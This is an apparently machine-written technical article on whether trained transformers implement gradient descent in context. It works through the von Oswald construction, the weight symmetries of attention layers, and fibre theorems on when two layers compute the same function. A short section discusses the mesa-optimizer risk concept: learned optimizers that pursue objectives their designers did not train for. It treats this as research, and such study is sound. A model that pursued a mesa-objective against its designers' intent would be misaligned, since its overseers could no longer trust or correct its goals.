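# Does a trained transformer implement gradient descent? Weight symmetries, equivalent circuits and the comparisons that can tell

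## What does it mean to say that a trained transformer implements gradient descent?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, each of them a vector of numbers, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers, which revise each token using information from the others. Training sets the network's weights, the entries of the matrices that the layers apply, and the weights then stay fixed. Even with fixed weights, a trained transformer can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given a few inputs with their correct outputs, followed by a new input, it often produces the correct output for the new input.

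The layers must then do what a change of weights does in ordinary learning. In 2022 and 2023, several groups proposed that they do this by running gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. It computes a model's error on some data, finds the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters lowers that error fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in that direction. Under this proposal, the model being trained is a small one that exists only in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes between prompt and prediction, and lasts only as long as the prompt.

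von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave the proposal an exact form. They wrote down, by hand, weights with which a single simplified attention layer performs one step of gradient descent, and then compared trained layers with these weights. The hand-built weights are "the construction" in what follows. That they work is a matter of a few lines of algebra. Whether training finds them, or something equivalent to them, or only something that gives the same answers, is much harder to establish.

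### Attention, with and without the softmax

Attention is the operation by which tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies each token $e_i$ by three learned matrices to get a key $k_i = W_K e_i$, a query $q_i = W_Q e_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V e_i$. To revise token $j$, it takes the inner product of that token's query with the key of every token $i$. This number, the score, fixes how heavily token $i$ counts, and the value $v_i$ fixes what token $i$ contributes. The layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its score, applies an output projection $P$, and adds the result to the old token:

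$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j).$$

This update is residual because the layer adds to the old token instead of replacing it. A head is one set of the four matrices. A layer may have several heads, whose outputs add.

Standard transformers apply a softmax to the scores, exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights on the tokens are positive and sum to one. The formula above has no softmax, so it describes linear self-attention. von Oswald and colleagues present this in their main text as their only departure from the standard layer, though they concede in their appendix that it is a major one.

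Writing out the keys, queries and values in terms of the tokens gives

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + W_{PV}\Big(\sum_i e_i e_i^\top\Big) W_{KQ}\, e_j, \qquad W_{PV} = P W_V,\quad W_{KQ} = W_K^\top W_Q.$$

The four matrices enter only through two products, the value-output product $W_{PV}$ and the key-query product $W_{KQ}$.

### Regression inside a prompt

Nearly all of this work uses linear regression as its test case. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ that obey $y_i = W x_i$ for some hidden matrix $W$, followed by a test input $x_{\text{test}}$ whose label the network has to predict. The experimenters draw a new $W$ for every prompt, so the network cannot store it in its weights during training and has to estimate it from the examples. Most of von Oswald and colleagues' experiments used ten noiseless examples per prompt, each with a ten-dimensional input and a single output. The setting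 is artificial, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the statistically natural answers are known in advance, so researchers can check which of them a network's predictions resemble. *Context Collapse* (2026) still uses the setting for that kind of control.

Each example occupies one token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, with the input in the upper part and the label in the lower part. The test token has $x_{\text{test}}$ above and a placeholder below, and the layer has to turn the placeholder into a prediction.

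Suppose now that somebody solved the same problem by ordinary gradient descent, starting from a linear model with weights $W_0$. The squared-error loss and the change that one step of size $\eta$ (the learning rate) makes to the weights are

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \|W x_i - y_i\|^2, \qquad \Delta W = -\eta\nabla L(W_0) = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

After the step, the model predicts $(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x_{\text{test}}$. An attention layer can change only tokens, not a weight matrix. But the updated model's error on an example is $(W_0 + \Delta W)x_i - y_i$, which equals $W_0 x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$. Keeping $W_0$ fixed and subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each label therefore gives the same loss as updating the weights. In this form, gradient descent operates on data, so an attention layer might perform it.

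### The construction

The weights that do so are, in block form with the input part first,

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I_x & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I_y\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I,$$

where $I_x$ and $I_y$ are identity matrices of the size of an input and of a label. The derivation is short. Multiplying a token by $W_K$ or $W_Q$ keeps its input and deletes its label, so $k_i = (x_i, 0)$ and $q_j = (x_j, 0)$, and the score is the inner product $x_i^\top x_j$. Multiplying by $W_V$ gives $v_i = (0,\; W_0 x_i - y_i)$, the error of the starting model on example $i$. The layer therefore adds to token $j$ the vector

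$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ W_0 x_i - y_i\end{pmatrix} x_i^\top x_j
= \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ \Big[\tfrac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top\Big] x_j\end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ -\Delta W\, x_j\end{pmatrix}.$$

The square bracket is $-\Delta W$ by definition, so the token $(x_j, y_j)$ becomes $(x_j,\; y_j - \Delta W x_j)$, which is the change of labels that corresponds to a gradient step. This is Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues, provided that the sum runs over the examples only, with the test token supplying a query but no key or value. When $W_0 = 0$, this condition makes no difference, because the test token's placeholder is zero and therefore so is its value.

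One case that can be checked by hand has two scalar examples, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, with initial weight $0$, learning rate $0.2$ and test input $0.5$. Here $P$ is $0.2/2 = 0.1$ times the identity, and each example's value is its label with the sign reversed.

| | Input | Label | Score with the test input | Value | Score times value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
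| Second example | 2 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The last column adds up to $-4$, and $P$ turns this into $-0.4$. The test token's label position therefore changes from $0$ to $-0.4$. Reversing the sign gives the prediction, $0.4$.

Gradient descent reaches the same prediction by a different calculation. The step changes the weight from $0$ to $0.1 \times (2\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 2) = 0.8$, so the prediction is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The loss falls from $3.25$ to $0.85$. The best weight for these two examples is $8/5 = 1.6$, which would predict $0.8$, so the step goes halfway. The layer also changes the examples' labels from $2$ and $3$ to $1.2$ and $1.4$, which are the errors that remain with the new weight, $2 - 0.8$ and $3 - 1.6$.

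The sign reversal at the end is partly arbitrary. A head applies the same operation to every token. The examples' labels must go down by $\Delta W x_j$ to record the remaining error, so the test token's label position also goes down and accumulates the prediction with the wrong sign. With a nonzero $W_0$, this placeholder starts at $-W_0 x_{\text{test}}$ and ends at $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$, and a final multiplication by $-1$ corrects the sign. Other papers place the minus sign differently. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) keeps the reversal at the read-out but uses a negative key-query product and a positive value matrix. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) computes only one prediction and never reuses the revised labels,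 so it has no minus sign. All three versions output $0.4$ on the example above when the step size is the same, so comparing their matrices entry by entry can mislead.

In the construction, $P$ also depends on $N$, the number of examples, but a trained layer can't adjust $P$ to the prompt. If we added a third example to the two above and kept $P$ at $0.1$, the layer would take a step with learning rate $0.3$ instead of $0.2$. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, count this dependence against the construction as an account of real language models. It matters little for a layer whose training prompts all have the same length, because $N$ is then constant.

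### Four claims in one sentence

"Transformers implement gradient descent" can mean at least four things, and people still conflate them. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) summarizes five earlier works as finding that the solver in a transformer is "basically the gradient descent algorithm", yet by its own description some of those works proved only that a transformer *can* implement certain algorithms. These claims need different evidence and would be refuted by different observations.

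The weakest claim, the existence claim, is that some setting of the weights makes the layer perform a gradient step. The derivation above proves this for linear self-attention, so experiments on trained networks have no bearing on it. A proof that the architecture cannot represent the algorithm would refute a claim of this kind, and such proofs exist for other algorithms. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs. Mahankali and colleagues point out that one linear self-attention layer cannot do this, because its output depends on the inputs only through sums and products of low degree. In the scalar example, the layer would have to divide $8$ by $5$ to get the least-squares weight, and it cannot, because the $5$ comes from the prompt. Shen and colleagues stress the difference between showing that suitable weights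 exist and showing that pretraining produces them, and they are right that the first lends the second very little support.

The function claim is that a trained layer gives the same prediction as a gradient step on every prompt. A single prompt on which the two differ by more than numerical error refutes it, but agreement on a single prompt is almost no evidence for it. In the example, the rule "answer with a fifth of the first label" also yields $0.4$. If the second label changes from $3$ to $4$, the gradient step predicts $0.5$, while the rule still yields $0.4$. Anyone making the function claim has to state the range of prompts it covers, because two rules may agree on prompts like those in training and differ on larger inputs.

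They also have to state which gradient descent they mean. The learning rate, the starting weights and perhaps a preconditioner are free to vary. (A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient, so that the step size differs by direction.) This freedom turns out to matter. Mahankali and colleagues proved that when the inputs are standard Gaussian, any single linear layer that minimizes the training loss computes one plain gradient step from zero. Ahn and colleagues found the minimum for Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, and there the layer computes a preconditioned step. Their formula gives the step size in a direction of variance $\lambda_i$ as

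$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

with $n$ the number of examples. For ten examples in two dimensions with variances $4$ and $1$ this comes to about $0.20$ and $0.63$. Plain gradient descent has one rate for both directions, so on such data a layer at the minimum refutes the function claim in its narrow form and confirms it in the wider one.

Both theorems concern the minimum of the training loss, and showing that training reaches it takes a further argument. Mahankali and colleagues credit concurrent work by Zhang and co-authors with such an argument for gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Another result from Mahankali and colleagues makes the function claim look less impressive. Under some symmetry conditions, the best layer still computed a gradient step for *linear* regression when the training labels came from nonlinear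 functions. Their explanation is that the architecture prevents the layer from exploiting anything more complex. Finding that a single linear layer computes a gradient step may therefore reveal as much about what such a layer can compute as about what training selects for.

von Oswald and colleagues saw that matching predictions were not enough. Having found close agreement between trained layers and gradient descent, they remarked that "the underlying algorithms could still be different", and went on to examine the weights. Their abstract accordingly makes a weights claim, that the weights found by training match the construction. No one expects the raw numbers to match. Multiply the key-query product in the example by $5$ and divide the value-output product by $5$, and the layer still predicts $0.4$, although its scores are now $2.5$ and $5$. A change of weights that leaves the output the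 same on every input is a symmetry, and the weights claim has to read "the same weights up to symmetry". To refute it, one must undo every symmetry and find a difference left over. That takes a complete list of the symmetries, since with an incomplete one a layer equivalent to the construction would look like a counterexample. If the weights claim is true, the function claim follows at once. The converse holds only if the symmetries account for all the ways in which different weights can compute one function.

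The remaining claim, the steps claim, is that the network passes through the same intermediate results as gradient descent on the way from prompt to prediction. It fails if gradient descent requires some intermediate quantity that the network never computes, or computes without using it for the output. Testing the claim requires naming those quantities first, which is awkward with a single layer. A textbook implementation of the example computes the new weight, $0.8$, and applies it to the test input. The attention layer as written above computes the scores $0.5$ and $1$ and uses them to weight the labels, and the number $0.8$ need not occur anywhere. The two predictions agree because the order of multiplication does not affect the result. Von Oswald and colleagues observe that one step from zero is the same formula as kernel smoothing, a method that predicts by weighting known labels according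 to how similar their inputs are to the new one. For one layer and one step, "it descends a gradient" and "it weights labels by similarity" describe the same arithmetic, so nothing inside the layer could show that one is right and the other wrong. The steps claim has real content only with several layers, where a first prediction has to precede a second.

### Mesa-optimizers

It matters which of these claims is true because von Oswald and colleagues state in their abstract that their trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", a term that carries some weight in AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for a trained network that itself runs an optimization process when it is used. They worried that such a network could pursue an objective different from the one its designers trained it on,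 and do so competently in situations that training never covered. They were explicit that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without optimizing anything. An existence proof cannot show that a trained network is a mesa-optimizer, because a flexible architecture can implement many algorithms that training never produces. The function claim cannot show it either, because by Hubinger and colleagues' criterion the evidence has to bear on how the network arrives at its output.

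Even the construction fits their definition only loosely, because they require an internal search for whatever scores high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. The construction never computes the loss, which is $3.25$ before the step and $0.85$ after it, and it compares no candidates. It applies a formula that its designers obtained by differentiating the squared error on paper. The construction does qualify under a looser definition that requires only carrying out a step of an optimization method, and so would a trained layer with the same mechanism. The same group's follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), is more cautious, offering "a concrete toy model" and calling for more work outside controlled settings. The objective in these toy models, squared error on the prompt, is harmless and fixed. If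 the objective were mean absolute error instead, the step in the example would use only the signs of the errors, moving the weight to $0.3$ and the prediction to $0.15$. No choice of $W_V$ can make the layer do that for labels of either sign, because multiplying a label by a matrix does not extract its sign.

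## Which changes of weights leave an attention layer's output unchanged?

The four matrices of a head affect its output only through the products $W_{KQ}$ and $W_{PV}$, so a change that preserves both products has no effect on any prediction. von Oswald and colleagues noted that their own construction isn't unique and that only the products have to match. In a linear layer, even the products can differ without changing the output.

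### The symmetries of one layer

Let $C$ be any invertible matrix with as many rows and columns as a key has entries. Replace $W_K$ by $CW_K$ and $W_Q$ by $C^{-\top}W_Q$, where $C^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $C$. The key-query product stays the same:

$$(CW_K)^\top (C^{-\top}W_Q) = W_K^\top C^\top C^{-\top}W_Q = W_K^\top W_Q.$$

The keys and queries may change, but their inner products, the scores, do not. In the scalar example, with the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ and the test input $0.5$, the construction produces the keys $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ and the query $(0.5,0)$. Choosing

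$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns the keys into $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The query happens to stay at $(0.5,0)$, and the scores are still $0.5$ and $1$. (Rotary position encodings, which many language models use, permit fewer choices of $C$.)

The value matrix $W_V$ and output projection $P$ can be changed in the same way, since $(PD^{-1})(DW_V) = PW_V$ for any invertible $D$ of the right size. The learning rate therefore has no fixed place in the weights. The construction stores the factor $\eta/N$ in $P$, but a layer with $P = I$ and a value matrix multiplied by $\eta/N$ computes the same output.

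Without softmax, multiplying $W_{KQ}$ by any nonzero number $\lambda$ and dividing $W_{PV}$ by $\lambda$ also leaves the output unchanged, as in the earlier example with a factor of $5$, because the output is proportional to each of these products. $\lambda$ can be negative, and $\lambda = -1$ turns the construction's signs into those of Ahn and colleagues.

An attention layer adds the outputs of its heads, so swapping the complete sets of matrices of two heads leaves the layer's output unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this reordering and the two matrix freedoms for standard attention. It does not list the exchange of $\lambda$, because that exchange changes the output when the layer uses softmax. Multiplying all scores by $5$ makes the softmax weights more unequal, and no rescaling of the values can undo that.

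Softmax creates another small redundancy if the layer adds a bias, a fixed vector, to every key. *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that this bias has no effect. It shifts every score of a given query by the same amount, and dividing by the sum of exponentials cancels the shift. Neither the construction nor the layers in the theorems below have biases.

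### Counting the lost dimensions

An invertible $a \times a$ matrix has $a^2$ free entries. If keys have $a$ entries and values have $c$, the weights of a single linear head can therefore vary in $a^2 + c^2 + 1$ dimensions without changing its output, where the 1 comes from $\lambda$. The table gives the count for the scalar example, where a token has two entries, and for regression with ten-dimensional inputs and one output, where a token has eleven. In both cases, all four matrices are square.

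| | Scalar inputs | Ten-dimensional inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the four matrices | 16 | 484 |
| Lost between keys and queries | 4 | 121 |
| Lost between values and output projection | 4 | 121 |
| Lost to the scalar $\lambda$ | 1 | 1 |
| Dimensions of the set of functions | 7 | 241 |

Morrow considers the usual design, in which $H$ heads divide the length of a token evenly among themselves, and finds that under softmax a fraction $1/(2H)$ of the weights' dimensions has no influence on the layer's output. With tokens of length $12$, for instance, there are $576$ weights whatever the number of heads. A single head loses $144 + 144 = 288$ dimensions, or half, while four heads with keys and values of length $3$ lose only $4 \times (9+9) = 72$. The loss never reaches zero, because even a head with keys of length one multiplies a query by a key, and only their product affects the output.

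A trained layer's position along these dimensions reflects its initialization and its optimizer, not the algorithm it has learned. The loss is constant along them, so its gradient has no component in those directions. Under gradient flow, the matrix $W_KW_K^\top - W_QW_Q^\top$ therefore keeps exactly its initial value throughout training, provided that the loss contains no penalty on the weights themselves. Two runs that learn the same function from different random starting points will thus generally end with different keys and queries. Morrow points out that optimizers with momentum can still move the weights along these dimensions, and observed such movement in small training runs.

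### Is the list complete?

Finding symmetries is easier than showing that there are no others. A function's fibre is the set of all weight settings that compute it. Zhao and colleagues call a group of symmetries complete if, in every fibre, it can turn any weight setting into any other. Completeness can fail even for a single neuron. In their example, the neuron outputs $ax + b$ when this is positive and $0$ otherwise. The weights $(a,b) = (0,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ both make it output zero for every input, but the neuron's known symmetry, rescaling by a positive number, cannot turn one pair into the other.

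In *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) worked out the exact fibres (sets of weights that give the same function) for a single linear attention head. "Lightning" is their word for attention without softmax. They first analyse the map from the separate matrices to their products, then the map from the products to the function.

Their Lemma 3.1 covers the step to the products. Suppose that keys have $a$ entries, no more than a token has, and that two pairs of key and query matrices give the same product $W_{KQ}$, which has rank $a$. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.) Then exactly one invertible $C$ turns the first pair into the second in the way described above. The rows of each key matrix form a basis of the $a$-dimensional space spanned by the columns of $W_{KQ}$, and exactly one invertible matrix converts one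 basis into the other. The key matrix and the product together determine the query matrix. The lemma is about matrix products in general, so it also applies to $P$ and $W_V$.

The construction as written violates the rank condition. Its key and query matrices have a row of zeros for each label entry. In the scalar example, both are $2 \times 2$ matrices with a single nonzero entry, so their product has rank one, but the lemma requires rank two. This means some key and query pairs have the right product but can't be reached by any $C$. For example, replacing $W_Q$ with the identity matrix still gives the right $W_{KQ}$, but no $C$ can make this change, because the identity has rank two and multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes the rank. A search for the $C$ that best aligns trained keys and queries with the construction's might therefore fail even if the trained layer is equivalent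 to the construction. Comparing the products avoids this problem.

For inputs with at least two tokens, Theorem 3.2 of Henry and colleagues gives all the pairs $(W_{KQ}, W_{PV})$ that compute a given function, as follows.

- If the function is zero, one of the two products is zero and the other is arbitrary.
- If both products have rank one, the fibre consists of the rescalings by $\lambda$ and of one further pair with its rescalings.
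- In every other case, the fibre consists of the rescalings alone.

The last case covers all weights except a set of measure zero, as long as tokens have at least two entries and either the output or the keys also have at least two.

The argument comes down to factoring polynomials. In the output at token $1$, consider the terms in which $e_1$ appears once and $e_2$ twice. Together they are

$$W_{PV}\,e_2\;\big(e_2^\top W_{KQ}\,e_1\big).$$

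The coefficient of any one entry of $e_1$ in any one entry of this output is a product of two linear expressions in $e_2$, one from a row of $W_{PV}$ and the other from a column of $W_{KQ}$. A product of linear expressions determines its factors up to order and constant multiples, so we still need to decide which factor comes from which matrix. If $W_{KQ}$ has rank two or more, at least two of its columns give expressions that are not multiples of each other. A row of $W_{PV}$ appears in products with both, so the factor the two products share must come from that row. Only a constant is then undetermined, and it must be the same for all the products. The same reasoning works with the roles reversed if $W_{PV}$ has rank two or more.

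(Henry and colleagues' own proof starts from the terms in a single token, and asserts there that a quadratic form of rank above one cannot be factored. This is false for $x^2 - y^2 = (x-y)(x+y)$. But the two-token terms, which they also use, are enough to prove the theorem.)

The second token is necessary. If a sequence had only one token $e$, its score with itself would be $e^\top W_{KQ}\,e$, which doesn't change when we add to $W_{KQ}$ a matrix equal to minus its own transpose. Regression prompts meet the condition because the test token attends to the examples. The theorem's layer has no residual connection, but the result also holds for a single layer with one, because adding the same input token to two outputs doesn't change the difference between them.

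For ten-dimensional inputs, the construction's key-query product has rank ten, so any other single linear head that computes the same function on all inputs must have the products $\lambda W_{KQ}$ and $W_{PV}/\lambda$ for some $\lambda$. The function claim and the weights claim are therefore equivalent here, and agreement on all inputs would prove that the weights match up to this scaling. This conclusion requires agreement on all inputs and does not follow from the existence of symmetries alone.

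Softmax attention weights add up to one, so if every token in the sequence is the same vector $x$, a single head outputs $W_{PV}\,x$ whatever the scores are. The head's function therefore determines $W_{PV}$, so a factor $\lambda$ can't be moved between $W_{PV}$ and $W_{KQ}$. Henry and colleagues prove that $W_{KQ}$ is then unique as well, provided that there are at least two tokens and the output isn't always zero.

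### When both products have rank one

The exceptional case of the theorem would be a footnote if the scalar example did not fall into it. There

$$W_{KQ} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{PV} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-0.1\end{pmatrix},$$

and both have rank one. A matrix of rank one is a column vector times a row vector, so write $W_{KQ} = kq^\top$ and $W_{PV} = hv^\top$. Here $k = q = (1,0)$, $v = (0,1)$ and $h = (0,-0.1)$. The head adds to token $j$

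$$\sum_i h\,(v^\top e_i)(k^\top e_i)(q^\top e_j).$$

The vector $v$ picks out what example $i$ contributes, and $k$ helps to fix how heavily it counts, but the formula treats the two identically. Exchanging them gives a second layer with the same output on every input:

$$W'_{KQ} = vq^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W'_{PV} = hk^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-0.1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

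The construction weights the examples by their inputs and sums their labels. The swapped layer exchanges the roles of inputs and labels. The table shows both layers at the test token, with the contributions measured after the output projection.

| | Construction: score | Construction: contribution | Swapped: score | Swapped: contribution | Score times contribution, in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
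| First example | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Second example | 1 | −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Each layer changes the placeholder to $-0.4$ and predicts $0.4$ after the sign reversal. No value of $\lambda$ turns one layer into the other, because the ratio of the two scores is $2$ in one and $1.5$ in the other. Each example has the same total effect in both layers, which differ only in how their weights divide that effect between the attention score ("how much") and the value ("what"). But anyone who recorded the attention scores would conclude that the construction compares inputs, which is the kernel-smoothing reading of a gradient step, and that the swapped layer does something else.

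For the construction itself, the swap is no longer possible when inputs have two or more dimensions, because its $W_{KQ}$ then has rank two or more. But the theorem rules out only an exact swap. If both products are close to rank one without reaching it, exchanging their dominant vectors gives a layer outside the fibre with almost the same output, and a measurement of finite precision would not separate the two.

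The exceptional case has measure zero, but training can still reach it because training doesn't draw weights at random. Henry and colleagues show that the functions in the exceptional case, together with the zero function, are the singular points of the set of all functions a head can compute, the points where this set is not smooth. They cite the argument from singular learning theory, a statistical theory of such sets, that learning often settles at singular points, and suggest that attention may be biased towards functions of very low rank. They did not test this on trained attention layers. Still, for one-dimensional regression the target of training is itself exceptional, so results for generic weights can't be assumed to hold for the trained layer.

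### Several heads with softmax

For standard attention with several heads, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, established when two layers compute the same function. Their Theorem 3.2 compares two layers with the same number of heads and the same dimensions, on four conditions:

- (a) neither keys nor values are longer than tokens;
- (b) in both layers, the key-query product and the value-output product of every head have full rank, which here means the length of a key and of a value respectively;
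- (c) no two heads of the first layer have the same key-query product;
- (d) no two heads of the second layer have the same key-query product.

Under these conditions, the two layers give the same output on every input of every length if and only if the first can be turned into the second by reordering its heads and, in each head, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the queries and keys and another such pair between the values and output projection. A softmax layer that meets these conditions therefore has no other symmetries.

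The main step of the proof shows that heads with distinct key-query products cannot cancel one another. If their outputs add up to zero on all inputs, each head's value-output product must be zero. When two layers agree on all inputs, their difference is a larger layer that always outputs zero. Every head of the first layer must therefore have a partner in the second with the same key-query and value-output products. Condition (b) then makes it possible to go from these products back to the separate matrices, as in Lemma 3.1 of Henry and colleagues. Conditions (c) and (d) exclude duplicated heads, between which the value-output product could be divided in any proportion.

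*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem so that the two layers having the same number of heads is a conclusion rather than an assumption. It adds that the conditions hold almost surely. The 2024 paper justifies them similarly, by noting that practitioners initialize the weights at random. Random initialization is a good reason to expect the conditions to hold at the start of training, but little reason to expect them to hold once training has moved the weights towards a special solution. The construction's matrices, for example, fail condition (b) until their empty rows are deleted.

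The theorem also needs the requirement that outputs match at every sequence length. Consider a sequence of only two tokens, $x$ and $y$, and two heads with opposite key-query products but the same $W_{PV}$. For two tokens, softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. If the first head gives $y$ the weight $p$, the second gives it $1-p$, because its scores have the opposite sign. The heads together output $W_{PV}(x+y)$, which doesn't depend on the key-query product, so all such pairs with the same $W_{PV}$ are equivalent on two-token inputs. This is no longer true with a third token. Tran and colleagues note in their appendix that a step of their proof can fail if the length is fixed. If all the prompts in a regression experiment have the same length, the theorem therefore assumes more than the experimenters have observed.

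Neither theorem covers several heads without softmax. Henry and colleagues leave that case open, and the ambiguity there is larger than a reordering.

### All inputs, or only the tested ones

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of symmetry. Under a strict symmetry, a change of weights preserves the output on every possible input. Under the two weaker kinds, it preserves the output on a particular batch of data, or preserves only an average over some distribution of data. Every strict symmetry is also a symmetry in both weaker senses, but a weaker symmetry need not be strict. Experiments can observe only the weaker kinds.

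The gap is easy to see in the scalar case. At the test token, a single linear head computes $x_{\text{test}}$ times

$$\alpha\sum_i x_i^2 + \beta\sum_i x_iy_i + \gamma\sum_i y_i^2,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the weights. The construction has $\beta = 0.1$ and the other two equal to zero, counting the sign reversal at the end. On the running prompt alone, $\alpha = 0.16$ with $\beta = \gamma = 0$ gives the same prediction, $0.16 \times 5 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, without using the labels at all.

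More test prompts help only if they differ in the right way. For example, with noiseless labels $y_i = wx_i$, a layer might score example $i$ by $(2y_i - 3x_i)\,x_{\text{test}}$ and sum the quantities $0.1\,(3y_i - 4x_i)$. When the slope $w$ is $1$, both brackets are $-x_i$, and their product $x_i^2$ equals $x_iy_i$. When the slope is $2$, the brackets are $x_i$ and $2x_i$, and their product $2x_i^2$ again equals $x_iy_i$. This layer therefore matches the construction on every prompt with slope $1$ or $2$, and even a million such prompts would show no difference. At slope $3$, the brackets are $3x_i$ and $5x_i$, and the prediction is five times too large. In exact arithmetic, three prompts with three different slopes and nonzero inputs would be enough to fix $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but only because we know that the layer is linear.

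The prompt format leaves further weights undetermined, however many prompts there are. The label position of the test token always starts at zero, so the entries of $W_{KQ}$ that multiply a query's label never affect the prediction. The experimenters also read only the label position of the output, so the rows of $W_{PV}$ that write into the input positions don't affect it either. With ten-dimensional inputs, this removes $11$ of the $121$ entries of $W_{KQ}$ and $110$ of the $121$ entries of $W_{PV}$. After accounting for the rescaling by $\lambda$, the layer's $484$ weights influence the prediction through $120$ numbers instead of $241$. With scalar inputs, the remaining parts are one column and one row, both of rank at most one, so the swap is available whatever the other weights are. Comparing a trained layer with the construction entry by entry is informative only about the parts of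 the two products that affect the prediction.

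## Does a trained single layer match the construction once the symmetries are removed?

A single linear layer trained on inputs that vary equally in all directions matches the construction as closely as anyone has measured. Von Oswald and colleagues found the match by experiment, and three other groups proved theorems that explain why training should produce it. The match covers only the weights that affect the training loss.

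### The experiment

von Oswald and colleagues trained one head without softmax on prompts of ten examples. They drew the ten entries of each input uniformly between −1 and 1, and computed the labels without noise from a hidden weight vector with standard normal entries. The optimizer, Adam, received 2,048 new prompts at every step, so the layer never saw a prompt twice. The four matrices were square, and their initial entries were very small, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

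As a control, they built a second layer from the construction, with $W_0 = 0$. Its only fitted parameter is the learning rate, compared with 484 fitted parameters in the trained layer. They chose the learning rate with the lowest squared error over 10,000 prompts.

One step does not get very far on this task. For uniform inputs in ten dimensions, a short calculation shows that the best step goes, on average, 51% of the way to the hidden weights and leaves 49% of the error that a constant prediction of zero would make. Least squares would make no error at all, because ten noiseless examples determine ten weights. This makes the comparison more informative. Two methods that solve a task perfectly have to agree, but there are many ways to be half wrong. (The figures of von Oswald and colleagues put the loss of gradient descent near 0.2, whereas inputs between −1 and 1 would give a mean squared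 error of about 1.65. Inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and a loss of half the squared error would give 0.21, so the plotted runs probably used those conventions. The percentages are the same either way.)

Von Oswald and colleagues compared the two layers on 10,000 further prompts, with five random seeds. They measured the distance between the layers' predictions and then compared the layers' sensitivities, the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the test input. Since both predictions are linear in the test input, each sensitivity equals the weight vector that the layer has implicitly fitted to the prompt, which is $0.8$ in the scalar example. They computed the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ignores their lengths, and the distance between them, which also reflects any difference in length. After training, the losses coincided, and they report "excellent agreement"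 on all three measures. The distances matter because a cosine near one is a lenient criterion. Even at 0.999, the component of one vector perpendicular to the other is 4.5% of its length.

They then turned to the weights. Because "the construction is not unique", as they put it, they first had to remove the unknown factor $\lambda$. If two equivalent layers differ by this factor, a layer with the averages of their products outputs

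$$\tfrac14\,(1+\lambda)\Big(1+\tfrac1\lambda\Big)$$

times as much. For $\lambda = 5$ this factor is $1.8$, and for $\lambda = -1$ it is zero, so averaging two perfect copies of the construction can produce a layer that predicts nothing.

In the construction, $W_{KQ}$ is the identity matrix except for a zero in the last diagonal entry. Von Oswald and colleagues compared the products $W_{KQ}$ and $W_{PV}$, which removed the freedom in the four separate matrices. They estimated $\lambda$ as the mean of the diagonal of the trained $W_{KQ}$, then divided $W_{KQ}$ by it and multiplied $W_{PV}$ by it. This only makes sense if the trained $W_{KQ}$ is already close to a multiple of the identity, as their plots show it was. They then averaged the rescaled products with those of the construction. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained layer and as gradient descent for several problem sizes,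 each with as many examples as input dimensions.

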